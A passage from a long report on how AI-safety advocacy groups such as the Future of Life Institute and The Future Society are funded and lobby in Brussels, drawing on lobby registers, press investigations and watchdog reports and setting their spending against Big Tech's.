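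The Future Society's entry listed four people who spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on EU policy, equivalent to two full-time posts. None had a pass to the Parliament. The group gave the same Boston address for its head office and its EU office. It listed work on the AI Act, the proposed AI liability directive, the Code of Practice, and other AI matters on which policymakers asked for its help.

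LobbyFacts also counts seven high-level meetings at the Commission, but there were six, because one meeting in August 2022 appears under each of a commissioner's two portfolios. All six were with members of commissioners' personal staff, and no commissioner attended. Four were with Werner Stengg, who advised on digital policy.

Three of the six meetings took place between 6 October and 30 November 2023, in the last weeks before the political deal on the AI Act that December, and all three were about the Act. Another two, in March and June 2024, were about how the Commission would put the Act into practice, including setting up the AI Office. This is good access at the right moments for a group with two full-time posts. The meetings don't show whether the Commission took any of the group's advice, and companies were meeting the same officials' colleagues far more often. Only 16% of the Commission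 meetings that Kergueno counted between December 2024 and April 2026 involved NGOs.

### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels and Berlin

As a non-commercial registrant, FLI does not have to publish its lobbying spending, but it chose to. In its entry for 2024, it declared annual spending of €446,619 on EU advocacy, including salaries and fees for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. This figure comes from Longterm Wiki, a website that uses a language model to check claims against their sources. According to the same check, FLI declared six people working on EU policy, equal to 3.25 full-time posts, and none with a pass to the Parliament. Longterm Wiki's older record listed five people and three passes, probably from an earlier version of the entry. These figures are second-hand, so they are worth comparing with the official entry before relying on them.

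The voluntary figure shows why a total budget is a poor guide to lobbying. EU advocacy accounted for roughly 3% of the $17.4 million FLI spent in 2024. That is still a considerable sum for a campaign on one area of law, but it is small compared with what industry spends. According to LobbyControl's *Report Lobby League 2026* (2026), 173 companies and trade associations each declare at least €1 million a year.

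The 2021 agreement requires firms that lobby for clients to list each client, the revenue from that client as a range, and the EU proposals concerned. The entry for the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors should therefore show roughly how much of the €446,619 it received and which proposals it worked on.

FLI also appears in the German parliament's lobby register, which has been compulsory since January 2022. The Bundestag's register uses nearly the same threshold as the EU's. A non-profit names donors who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its total gifts that year, and states the amounts in narrow bands. In its entry for 2025, FLI reported between €38.49 million and €38.50 million in gifts. The Lightcone Foundation gave at least €38.46 million of that as an unrestricted donation, and all other donors together gave between €20,000 and €40,000.

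FLI's audited accounts for 2024 named no donors, but the German entry names one, at least for 2025. The entry also makes it more likely that FLI relies on Buterin's money, because Kindora reports that FLI itself endowed the Lightcone Foundation.

If so, FLI doesn't have to persuade anyone else to support it, and its income doesn't indicate how many people share its aims. No rule in Brussels or Berlin requires it to show that anyone shares them.

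FLI's German entry is in some ways less informative than its European one. FLI declared zero lobbying costs and zero full-time equivalent staff, but named three people who lobby for it: Max Tegmark (its president), Mark Brakel and Anna Hehir. It described its contacts with German politicians as occasional, which may explain the zeros. Even a few meetings and events cost something, though, so its actual spending was presumably above zero.

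The EU form records which laws an organisation is trying to influence, while the German register also records what the organisation wants those laws to contain. The Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) gives FLI's aim for the AI Act as the regulation of GPAI models. FLI filed this in June 2024, when the text was already settled, so it came too late to give anyone notice. A year later, while the Code of Practice could still be changed, the Bundestag's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025) recorded FLI's goal that the Code should make testing by qualified and independent third parties compulsory.

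### The other three groups

Searches for Pour Demain, SaferAI and the Centre for Future Generations found no Register entry. They may still be registered, since an organisation's legal name may differ from its public one, and a group that meets Commission managers must have an entry. Without the entries, this account cannot give their declared budgets, lobbying staff or largest contributors. For SaferAI and Pour Demain, the best evidence on funding remains the donors' own lists.

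The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) discloses more, because its Dutch foundation publishes the yearly form that the Netherlands requires of charities with public-benefit status. The form lists spending on lobbying and advocacy separately from spending on research and public information. The Register no longer requires non-commercial groups to report a figure for lobbying and advocacy.

The Dutch form for 2024 also lists the board of the Centre for Future Generations. Its chairman is T.S. Schuurman, presumably Steven Schuurman, whose Dreamery Foundation provided core funding. If so, a major funder of the group also chairs the board that oversees its work. This is common in young foundations and breaks no rule, but it would be a closer tie between donor and group than any on record for The Future Society or SaferAI. It is unrelated to EA.

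### What the Register leaves out, and where else to look

The Register has no place for a list of board members, and it would not have revealed who controls MCC Brussels. To find that out, Átlátszó and its partners used the think tank's founding documents, which show that a Hungarian company can propose at least half of its directors, and a declaration of beneficial ownership that MCC Brussels had filed in Belgium. Finding out how much say a donor has in a Brussels group requires documents like these as well as the list of contributors.

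The register also gives little information about contacts with the Parliament and the member states, which mattered most for the GPAI rules. LobbyFacts pages list only meetings with the Commission. MEPs publish their meetings elsewhere, and Kergueno found that only slightly more than half of them use an organisation's official name when they do, so nobody can reliably count a group's meetings with MEPs. The member states promised to apply the registration rule to their ambassadors in Brussels only during their six-month Council presidency and the six months before it. The EU's database does not record meetings with national ministries, such as those in Paris or Rome.

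Fellows are also hard to find in the Register. Organisations report how many people work on EU policy and for what share of their time, but they have to name only their legal representative, their head of EU relations and anyone with a pass to the Parliament. If a fellowship programme pays a young researcher's stipend directly, the money never enters the budget of the think tank where the researcher works. The think tank could then report its finances accurately without its entry showing that a donor was paying for one of its staff.

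The Register's official website shows an organisation's current entry, and the auditors found that earlier information could disappear when a lobbyist left the Register and came back under a new number. LobbyFacts has kept copies since 2012, which is why The Future Society's figures for 2023 are still easy to find. It updates from the Register every day, but lobbyists often change their entries only once a year, according to Dataharvest's guide for journalists, *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025). Moskovitz's 2026 grant to The Future Society will therefore probably not appear in an entry before 2027.

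American tax filings can fill some of these gaps. Charities in the United States file a yearly public return, which leaves out the names of their donors but lists their grants to other American organisations. The Future Society's return therefore won't identify its donors. But because its head office is in Boston, the returns of FLI, the McGovern Foundation and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation should all show what they paid it in dollars, which would also clear up the confusion over currency.

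The most useful document on FLI's funding would be the Lightcone Foundation's tax return. American private foundations must disclose their contributors as well as their grants, so if Lightcone files as one, its return would show whether the money now supporting FLI originally came from FLI. Audited accounts, like those FLI attaches to its German entry, are better for totals.

Tax returns are also of limited use for tracing funding. Readers could confirm the €377,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's return, but not whose money it was. A search found no tax returns for DALHAP Investments or the Laidir Foundation, which together provided just over half of The Future Society's budget in 2023. The Future Society presumably knows who they are, but the present rules don't require it to disclose this.

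## What journalists reported

Public records show part of the Brussels groups' funding but very little about what it achieves, which journalists can find out by asking people. Since 2022, journalists have written a good deal about effective altruism and AI policy, but most of that coverage is about Washington and London. The best-known story about Brussels was the earliest, and it covered only one of the five groups.

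### The Future of Life Institute in 2022

Late in 2022 Politico Europe ran a story about FLI's work on the AI Act, under a headline that began "Stop the killer robots!". The story tied the institute's Brussels office to Elon Musk and effective altruism, and reported that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to FLI.

FLI's main demand at the time concerned general-purpose AI, which the draft under negotiation would have exempted from the Act altogether. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, spoke against the exemption by video link at a European Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022. According to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), this was FLI's first appearance at the Parliament, and Tegmark asked that general-purpose systems meet Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The exemption would have suited the developers of such systems by leaving the duties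 to the businesses that built products with them.

Politico reported that the lobby group had billionaire backers, but also that it was asking for rules that two of the technology industry's largest companies opposed. That makes it hard to believe the group was simply a front for the industry, though it doesn't settle whether a few rich donors should have so much say.

The link to Musk, an early donor, was also a poor indication of who was funding the work in 2022, because Buterin had made a far larger gift the year before. The link to effective altruism was more damaging because the story appeared around the time FTX collapsed. FLI maintains that it is not affiliated with the movement.

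It is harder to judge how much FLI had won. Its EU team had begun the year with only Brakel and Uuk, and a team that small could hardly have pushed lawmakers into something they didn't already find reasonable. The political deal on the Act was still a year away, and before then ChatGPT gave governments and MEPs their own reason to think about general-purpose models. FLI made the argument early, which may have mattered more than its money.

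### Rishi Sunak and the risk of extinction

Politico returned to the subject in September 2023, this time covering Britain. Its story, "How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", attributed the prime minister's worry that AI could wipe out humanity to the influence of the existential risk movement, which overlaps heavily with effective altruism.

Sunak's words fit this account. In a speech that autumn, he quoted a statement published on 30 May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Dustin Moskovitz had signed it, but so had Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in the field. Any of these signatures could have led a prime minister to take the statement seriously. The speech shows that the movement's central idea had reached the top of the British government, but not whether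 donors' money was the reason.

### Paid fellows in Washington

A month later, Politico published its story with the most evidence about money. It covered the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical knowledge and places them in American government offices and think tanks for one or two years. Open Philanthropy had given the institute nearly $3 million to start.

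Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the findings for Fortune readers. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and influential think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and the three senators closest to him on the subject each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Another fellow had gone straight from a job at OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had recently announced plans for licensing AI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

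All of this was legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows American non-profits to pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in Congress or the federal government.

One of the two objections Politico's sources raised was that the fellows belonged to a network that was preoccupied with long-term risks and would distract Congress from rules that could restrain technology companies immediately. The proposal for licences doesn't fit this objection very well, since a licence requirement is quite a strong restraint, though large companies may find a licence easier to get than their smaller rivals.

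The other objection was conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, an American watchdog, raised it in a later article in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He described the arrangement as the AI industry inserting its staff into Congress, where they might write the laws that govern it.

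Stretton's description is only partly right. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, and one fellow had worked there. But Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, and some of the policies its fellows worked on, such as limits on chip exports, cost American companies sales. The objection is stronger if it leaves out the industry, because a donor with firm views on a policy was paying people to advise the legislators who would decide it, which is awkward even if the donor stood to gain nothing.

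Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and doesn't screen applicants for their opinions, and that the host office alone decides what a fellow works on. Someone close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about both export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments. Fellows were also placed in both parties' congressional offices, nine in Republican ones and six in Democratic ones.

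These replies address the suspicion that someone was giving the fellows orders, but they are less relevant to how fellows are selected. A senator who needs help with AI and has no budget for it will probably take whoever comes free of charge, and Horizon chooses who is available. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described the same programme mainly as a remedy for lawmakers' poor grasp of technology, so a reader could accept every fact in Politico's story and still think the programme is good.

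Lazzaro's claim that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence went beyond the evidence. Horizon published profiles of its own fellows, and the Examiner used two of them in its article. Lazzaro also put the combined federal lobbying bill of the five largest technology companies, Google and Microsoft among them, at almost $69 million for 2022, which is more than twenty times Horizon's starting grant.

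Some effective altruists complained that Politico asked for less proof from the movement's critics than from its defenders. But one of them thought the story raised a real question about whether EA funders avoided paying for public campaigns to pause AI for fear of losing influence with AI companies.

The Examiner reported in the second half of 2025 that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation has passed on millions more from donors it doesn't name. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of foreign ones. The newspaper asked his office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, and got no answer. Even in Washington, where journalists could name the fellows' offices and the sums, they did not show that a fellow had changed the text of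 a law.

### How the American and British stories shaped the debate in Brussels

The two stories of 2023 quickly merged. A note in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* said Politico had tracked the growing influence of EA-linked organisations in both countries, then mentioned FLI as another organisation worried about an AI apocalypse. By then a reader could easily have thought they all belonged to one international network.

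Together the stories form a narrative that is easy to apply elsewhere. In it, a billionaire pays an organisation with a neutral name, the organisation places people close to the officials who write the rules, and the officials start to worry about distant catastrophes while present harms continue. The vocabulary also lasted. Politico used "Doomers" in a headline two years before David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), a report about officials at the AI Office, presents the same opposition between effective altruism and human rights.

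The same may be true of Brussels, but the evidence from Washington cannot prove it. Politico reported on particular people in particular offices, and nobody has published a comparable list for the EU institutions. The American statute that lets a non-profit pay a congressional adviser does not apply in Brussels. Donors pay for EU fellowships, but their public grant lists don't show where the fellows went.

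Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in a single year, about six times the $1.95 million in Open Philanthropy's published grants to Talos and Training for Good, the two organisers of European fellowships. A smaller programme can still matter in Brussels, where there are fewer AI specialists to compete with. But readers who apply the reporting on the American programme to Brussels will imagine an operation several times larger than the one on record.

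The objection that extinction risk distracts from other harms also applies differently in the EU. Congress had passed no general AI law, so time spent on extinction could plausibly delay a first set of rules on discrimination or privacy. The EU's draft already contained bans and duties for high-risk uses before FLI began its campaign, and the duties for general-purpose models were added to those. Rights advocates can still argue that the AI Office has limited staff who should spend their time on other risks, but that is a dispute about enforcement, and the American reporting is not relevant to it.

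Britain is also a poor comparison because a prime minister with a small circle of advisers can change the government's priorities in weeks. An EU law needs a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and a large majority of the member states' governments, so capturing one set of advisers achieves much less.

### Press coverage of money in Brussels

Searches in English, French, German and Dutch found no press investigation of AI safety donors and the Brussels groups they support, apart from Politico's 2022 story about FLI. The German and Dutch articles found explained the movement's ideas, described Musk's ties to FLI or retold the story about Sunak. The searches in French, German and Dutch were brief, and specialist outlets put much of their reporting behind paywalls, so the searches may have missed an investigation.

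The closest reporting on this subject is a broader inquiry into think tanks, published by the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money in October 2025. Its reporters Salsabil Fayed, Alistair Keepe and Ada Homolova added up the funding of Brussels' most influential think tanks. In a podcast episode about the findings, *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe’s policymaking*, the outlet put the American share at a third.

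The summary by The Good Lobby (2025), a group that campaigns for more transparent lobbying, gives the amounts as at least €115 million out of roughly €350 million. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than €7 million on leading think tanks in 2023. The summary also names Bill Gates, but no AI safety donor. Experts told Follow the Money that such money could help American commercial and political interests gain influence while the EU was regulating American technology companies. Some European think tanks had received letters from the US authorities warning them against holding events on gender or diversity.

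The investigation is relevant to the AI safety groups because it shows that heavy dependence on American money is common in Brussels, but it doesn't show how any of those groups used such money. It may have left out AI safety donors only because their grants were too small. Tallinn's largest grant to The Future Society, $336,000 in 2025, would be about a quarter of one percent of the American total, and reporters ranking funders by size would stop long before reaching it.

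A French government adviser has since questioned what the headline figure means. In *Think tanks in Brussels*, a paper for the French High Commission for Strategy and Planning, Blum (2026) called Follow the Money's work the only recent public study of the subject. Blum attributed much of the American total to large, wholly American institutions such as Carnegie, the German Marshall Fund and the Atlantic Council, some of which have no permanent office in Brussels. For 21 think tanks that deal mainly with European affairs, Blum could confirm about €4 million a year from American sources, which is a minimum because many think tanks don't publish complete figures.

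Blum's sample includes only one of the five AI groups, the Centre for Future Generations. Blum ranks it sixteenth for diversity of funding, near the bottom, with a score of 0.017 out of 1. Bruegel, an economic policy think tank with 60 funders, scores 1.

The score is the average of two scales. One runs from a single funder (0) to 60 funders (1), and the other from one type of funder, such as companies or foundations, to five types. CFG has three funders of one type, so it gets 2/59 on the first scale and 0 on the second:

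(0.034 + 0) / 2 = 0.017

The method classifies funders by name alone, which is a weakness for the EA-linked groups. The Future Society declared five contributors for 2023 and would score 0.03 if all five counted as foundations. If DALHAP Investments counted as a company, the score would rise to 0.16, enough to overtake the Migration Policy Institute in the ranking. A contributor that nobody can identify would thus make the group's funding look more diverse. The score also leaves out how much each funder gives, which is usually what readers worry about.

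Blum writes that researchers often take their own ideas to foundations, so a grant doesn't show that the funder dictated the result. In Blum's view, the bias comes from the overall effect of money being easier to find for some subjects than for others. A single source of money may also be able to put pressure on the organisation it funds. This account would apply equally well to Tallinn's grants or to the rights groups' foundations, but Blum did not examine either.

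Among the EA-linked groups in Brussels, FLI was the subject of one prominent story in 2022, about its lobbying and its ties. The searches found no journalistic investigation of The Future Society, SaferAI or Pour Demain, so neither critics nor the groups themselves can cite one as evidence of wrongdoing or of a clean record. The owners of DALHAP Investments are an obvious place for a reporter to start.

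### Donors who pay for journalism

Some of the same donors also finance reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places early-career reporters in newsrooms and pays them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell names Open Philanthropy as its largest donor. FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given it between $100,000 and $1 million. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to sixteen in 2025, with places at Bloomberg, the Guardian, NBC News and others.

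The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. This is weak evidence of bias, since any reporter hired to cover AI would write about those subjects, and the Examiner didn't compare the fellows with reporters whom Tarbell doesn't pay. Many of the articles it listed were about deepfakes, bigotry in AI models, cheating or the energy use of data centres, subjects much closer to the rights camp's worries than to fears of extinction. The Examiner also described FLI as funded by Open Philanthropy, although the grants on record ended in 2020.

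Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy from the centre, and that donors have no say over the journalism. Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their ideology. This seems at odds with how it recruited for the 2025 programme on the effective altruism movement's forum. There, Tarbell described its ideal applicants as people who want a career in journalism and are "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence", and it recommended journalism as a neglected career for people who want to reduce those risks. The wording may have been meant for that forum's readers, but a newsroom could reasonably ask which description Tarbell follows when it selects fellows.

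When a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including FLI, NBC disclosed that FLI helps fund the Tarbell centre, which pays the reporter's salary.

The same problem could arise in Brussels. The 2025 call lists Euractiv, a news site specialising in EU policy, as a host newsroom, and offers nine-month placements with stipends of up to $50,000. Searches did not show whether a fellow worked there or covered Brussels for another outlet. A fellow at Euractiv would very likely have had to write about the AI Act, which FLI was lobbying on while helping to fund the fellowship.

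Tarbell also pays experienced reporters for single projects, with grants of $1,000 to $20,000. Roush (2026) reported in *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications* that the centre was inviting proposals worldwide, including for work that "tracks the influences shaping AI policy". An investigation into who finances the Brussels groups would qualify, but the reporter would have to tell readers that some of the donors under scrutiny had helped pay for it.

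## What the lobbying watchdogs reported

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two watchdogs that investigate who funds lobbying, published at least five reports on the AI Act and its rules between 2023 and 2026, some of them jointly. All five are about technology companies. Two cite AI safety groups as sources, but searches found no report by either watchdog on those groups' donors.

### Who the watchdogs are

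Corporate Europe Observatory is a research and campaign group that challenges corporate influence on EU policy. LobbyControl, based in Cologne, does similar work on German and EU politics. They request documents under freedom of information laws, count the meetings that politicians and officials declare, and interview insiders, often anonymously. They also campaign, and LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) calls for a legally binding lobby register and a "firewall", modelled on the EU's existing commitment to limit tobacco lobbying, to protect decisions on digital rights from the largest technology companies.

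LobbyControl gets most of its support from its members. LobbyControl (2026) recorded €1.10 million in membership contributions and €230,000 from foundations for 2025, and the group ended that year with a deficit of about €119,000. Corporate Europe Observatory relies on individual donors and on grants from trusts and foundations. According to its *Who we are*, it refuses money from companies and EU institutions to protect its independence, and publishes its accounts and a table of the foundations that support it.

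The Packard Foundation's page *Stichting Corporate Europe Observatory* lists a $100,000 grant to the watchdog in 2023 to counter myths about the cost of tackling climate change. The foundation's money came from a founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, so the watchdog has received part of a fortune made in technology even though it refuses corporate money. Nothing connects this grant with its work on AI.

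Transparency International EU accepts money from a wider range of sources. *Who supports us* lists €100,000 from the European Commission and $60,000 in general support from Open Society Foundations. The organisation also receives free advertising from Google. Open Society Foundations also helps fund the rights camp's work on AI. Watchdogs that investigated private foundations in AI policy would often be examining the kind of institution that funds them, although LobbyControl depends on such foundations much less.

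### Counting meetings

Schyns (2023), in *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, counted the meetings on AI that MEPs had declared by mid-January 2023. Parltrack, a project that collects data from the Parliament's website, supplied records of 35,287 lobby meetings on all subjects. Schyns selected the 1,012 that mentioned AI in their title or related fields. These meetings involved 551 lobbyists, whom Schyns sorted into types using public information.

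Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (November 2023) used the same method for its parliamentary figures and also covers meetings of senior Commission officials.

| Meetings on AI | Total | Industry and trade associations | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, up to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | about 13% |
| MEPs, January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | about 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

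Google alone had ten of the Commission meetings, only two fewer than all civil society organisations together. The Parliament was more open to civil society. Google led Schyns's list with 28 meetings, but the European consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, and European Digital Rights had 11 to Meta's 10. A well-known NGO could get about as many meetings there as a large company, so industry's lead came mostly from the number of companies and associations lobbying.

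The parliamentary counts certainly understate the number of meetings. In the period Schyns studied, only the MEPs leading work on a law had to declare their meetings, and two of them, both from the far-right Identity and Democracy group, declared none. Parliamentary assistants did not have to declare any, although one told Schyns that assistants do much of the drafting and that good lobbyists know it. More of the missing meetings may have been with industry than with civil society, since the centre-right and liberal groups accounted for 61% of the recorded industry meetings and the smaller left-wing groups for nearly half of those with civil society.

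None of the AI safety groups was in Schyns's top ten. Schyns would have counted their meetings either as civil society or as academia and think tanks, two categories that together made up a quarter of the total. The Future Society met a commissioner's staff about the Act on 6 October 2023, so it may account for one of the twelve civil society meetings in the later count. If so, the watchdog's evidence that civil society had too little access includes a meeting that a critic of EA money might cite as evidence of privileged access.

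### What the companies wanted

To find out what lobbyists asked for, which meeting counts don't show, Corporate Europe Observatory relied on papers that companies had sent to the Commission and member states. It obtained many of them from the Swedish government, which was useful because the Council's negotiations are otherwise very hard to follow.

In 2022 Google and Microsoft argued that the Act's rules for high-risk systems should apply only to businesses that adapted a general-purpose model for a risky purpose, not to its developer. Schyns thought this would leave a huge gap in the law, because few small companies will ever build such a model themselves.

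FLI was campaigning against the same exemption at the time, but Schyns doesn't mention FLI, effective altruism or Open Philanthropy, even though Politico had published its story about FLI only a few months earlier. FLI's request was also not the strictest. Schyns reports that the Greens and the Left wanted the Act to treat all such systems as high-risk, while Renew, the liberal group, proposed that the original developers should have to meet only the requirements that Tegmark had named at the Parliament's hearing in March 2022. Schyns counted Renew's proposal among those that matched Big Tech's arguments, though nothing suggests that Renew got the idea from FLI, and FLI may have wanted more than Tegmark asked for that day.

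By late 2023 the negotiators were discussing extra duties for a top tier of "very capable foundation models", an early version of the Act's rules on systemic risk. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the tiered plan became public, Microsoft urged member states to regulate only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory took this as evidence of inside knowledge. Meta sent a 134-page table of the three institutions' positions, with a column of its own wording for dozens of articles. The Future Society, a non-profit with two full-time posts on EU policy, could hardly have produced such a document.

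Corporate Europe Observatory used The Future Society's research twice in this account. It quoted the group's charge that developers warn regulators about the dangers of their models while racing to build more dangerous ones, and it cited the group's estimate that about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, would fall into the top tier. Both times it named the group without saying what kind of organisation it was, who funded it or that it was lobbying on the Act.

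### The remark about existential risk

Corporate Europe Observatory came closest to criticizing the catastrophic-risk camp near the end of the same investigation. It wrote that the focus on existential risk was useful to Big Tech because it gave companies access to politicians and let them look responsible by making voluntary promises about the distant future, while distracting from present harm. The organization was writing about companies and did not name any donor or advocacy group in that passage.

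The watchdog's own documents give this argument mixed support. Microsoft's request to regulate only the most capable models would have exempted most models from the new duties, and a debate about catastrophe makes that narrow focus easier to defend. But Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier, which it would have had little reason to do if talk of extreme risks led only to harmless promises. Corporate Europe Observatory also doesn't treat every warning about advanced AI as a distraction. It recalls with some sympathy how the Commission's expert group did not take the philosopher Thomas Metzinger seriously when he proposed red lines for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

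AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group in the rights camp, makes a longer version of the argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. It points out that the Commission's documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement that Sunak had quoted and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, then praised American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, according to AlgorithmWatch, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

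AlgorithmWatch doubts that the companies planned this in secret and thinks it more likely that they saw how useful the idea was. The weakening came after the warning, but that doesn't show that the warning caused it. France, Germany and Italy were also resisting rules on foundation models that autumn, and France and Germany had an obvious motive in hoping to build their own AI industries.

A separate position paper from AlgorithmWatch does name Open Philanthropy, stating that it directed $336 million to research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The paper cites this alongside grants from OpenAI and a British government project to show how much money goes towards preventing a disaster caused by superintelligent AI. The figure is for research, so it doesn't measure spending on lobbying in Brussels.

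### Access to the Code of Practice

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, about the drafting of the Code of Practice. They relied on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission had appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, and some 1,000 participants could comment.

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. It also invited the companies that develop the models to separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Nearly half of the invited companies, fifteen in all, were American. The other 350 or so organisations could not attend, and sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes the organisers had promised.

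Participants in the meetings open to everyone submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. They couldn't speak without a speaking slot, and they could respond to others only with emojis. Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, said the organisers told them that only minor changes were possible by then.

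Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered by other organisations, but they had better access. The watchdogs' best evidence that this access influenced the draft is that Google and Microsoft demanded, in identical words, that large-scale illegal discrimination be removed from the list of risks companies must assess, and the next draft removed it. The drafters may have had other reasons, and the companies could have persuaded them through their papers, without any workshop.

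The watchdogs quoted staff of two AI safety groups. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain was not very critical and saw the arrangement as a possible compromise. Risto Uuk, who leads FLI's EU policy work, was blunter, saying that in trying to be friendly to business the Commission was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech", and that the Trump administration was pressing the EU not to enforce its rules. The watchdogs introduced Uuk by his job and his newsletter on the AI Act, which makes him sound like an expert observer, but FLI was also lobbying on the Code, as its German register entry shows.

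The watchdogs looked much harder at the contractors who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, the Centre for European Policy Studies, is a think tank whose corporate members include Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year for access to its task forces and a say in its research priorities. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the watchdogs that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest but may still be a political problem. Examining the contractors more closely than the people quoted was reasonable, because sources said the contractors reviewed or summarised the comments that went to the drafters.

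### Later reports

The watchdogs' other work on the Act also concentrates on industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) covers the technical standards that will set out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Private organisations write these standards, with large companies well represented. Schyns had already found that the European standards bodies would not reveal who sat on their AI committee. This secrecy makes industry's role hard to trace, and it would also hide any donor-funded experts, such as those from SaferAI if it had any there.

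Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's plan to loosen its digital laws with technology companies' requests. Searches found no similar comparison between the AI Act's final text and the proposals published by FLI or The Future Society. They did not separately cover Transparency International EU or the French watchdog Observatoire des multinationales, so one of them may have published such a report.

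Such a report could examine the staff of the AI Office. Bertuzzi wrote in March 2026 that many officials in its safety unit have links to effective altruism. Watchdogs already collect this kind of information about companies. Schyns reported that three quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had once worked for a public body in the EU or a member state. A similar list of AI Office staff and their past employers, grants and fellowships would show whether any of them had come through programmes that effective altruist donors paid for. Corporate Europe Observatory has already pursued a non-profit over its funding, in its complaint against MCC Brussels.

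### How industry's spending compares with FLI's

The sums involved help explain why the watchdogs concentrate on companies. Technology companies and their associations declared annual EU lobbying costs of €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The latest total covers 733 registered organisations (TechCentral.ie, 2025). Meta spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each, according to *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025).

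FLI declared €446,619 in lobbying spending for 2024, about 0.3% of the industry's total. Meta spent more than 22 times as much. If all five AI safety groups had spent as much as FLI, their combined total would have been €2.2 million, about 1.5% of the industry's. The industry had 890 full-time lobbyists, up from 699 in 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. FLI had the equivalent of 3.25. The industry spent about €170,000 per lobbyist and FLI about €137,000, so the industry spends more mainly because it has far more lobbyists.

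This comparison exaggerates the gap on AI. The €151 million also pays for lobbying on competition, privacy, online content and other subjects, while FLI's EU work is mostly about AI. The Register doesn't divide spending by subject. If only a tenth of the industry's money went to lobbying on AI, that would still be €15.1 million, or 34 times FLI's figure. FLI's figure also excludes donors' grants for fellowships, since training people doesn't count as lobbying.

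The industry figures are also self-declared. For its 2026 ranking, LobbyControl looked at 189 corporate entries of at least €1 million and left out 16 that seemed implausibly high. It suspects some other large lobbies report too little. The ranking's technology total, €73 million, is lower because it covers only the industry's 23 biggest spenders, so it doesn't mean spending has halved.

The money also buys regular contact with EU institutions. Von Eynern and Schnock (2026) reported in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*, a paper for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, that the technology industry held slightly more than one meeting a day with the Commission and almost two a day in the Parliament in the first half of 2025. They described civil society and independent research as underfunded by comparison, and recommended public money for independent expertise on technology.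 They did not discuss the private donors who already pay for some of that expertise.

### Should watchdogs name the funders of groups they quote?

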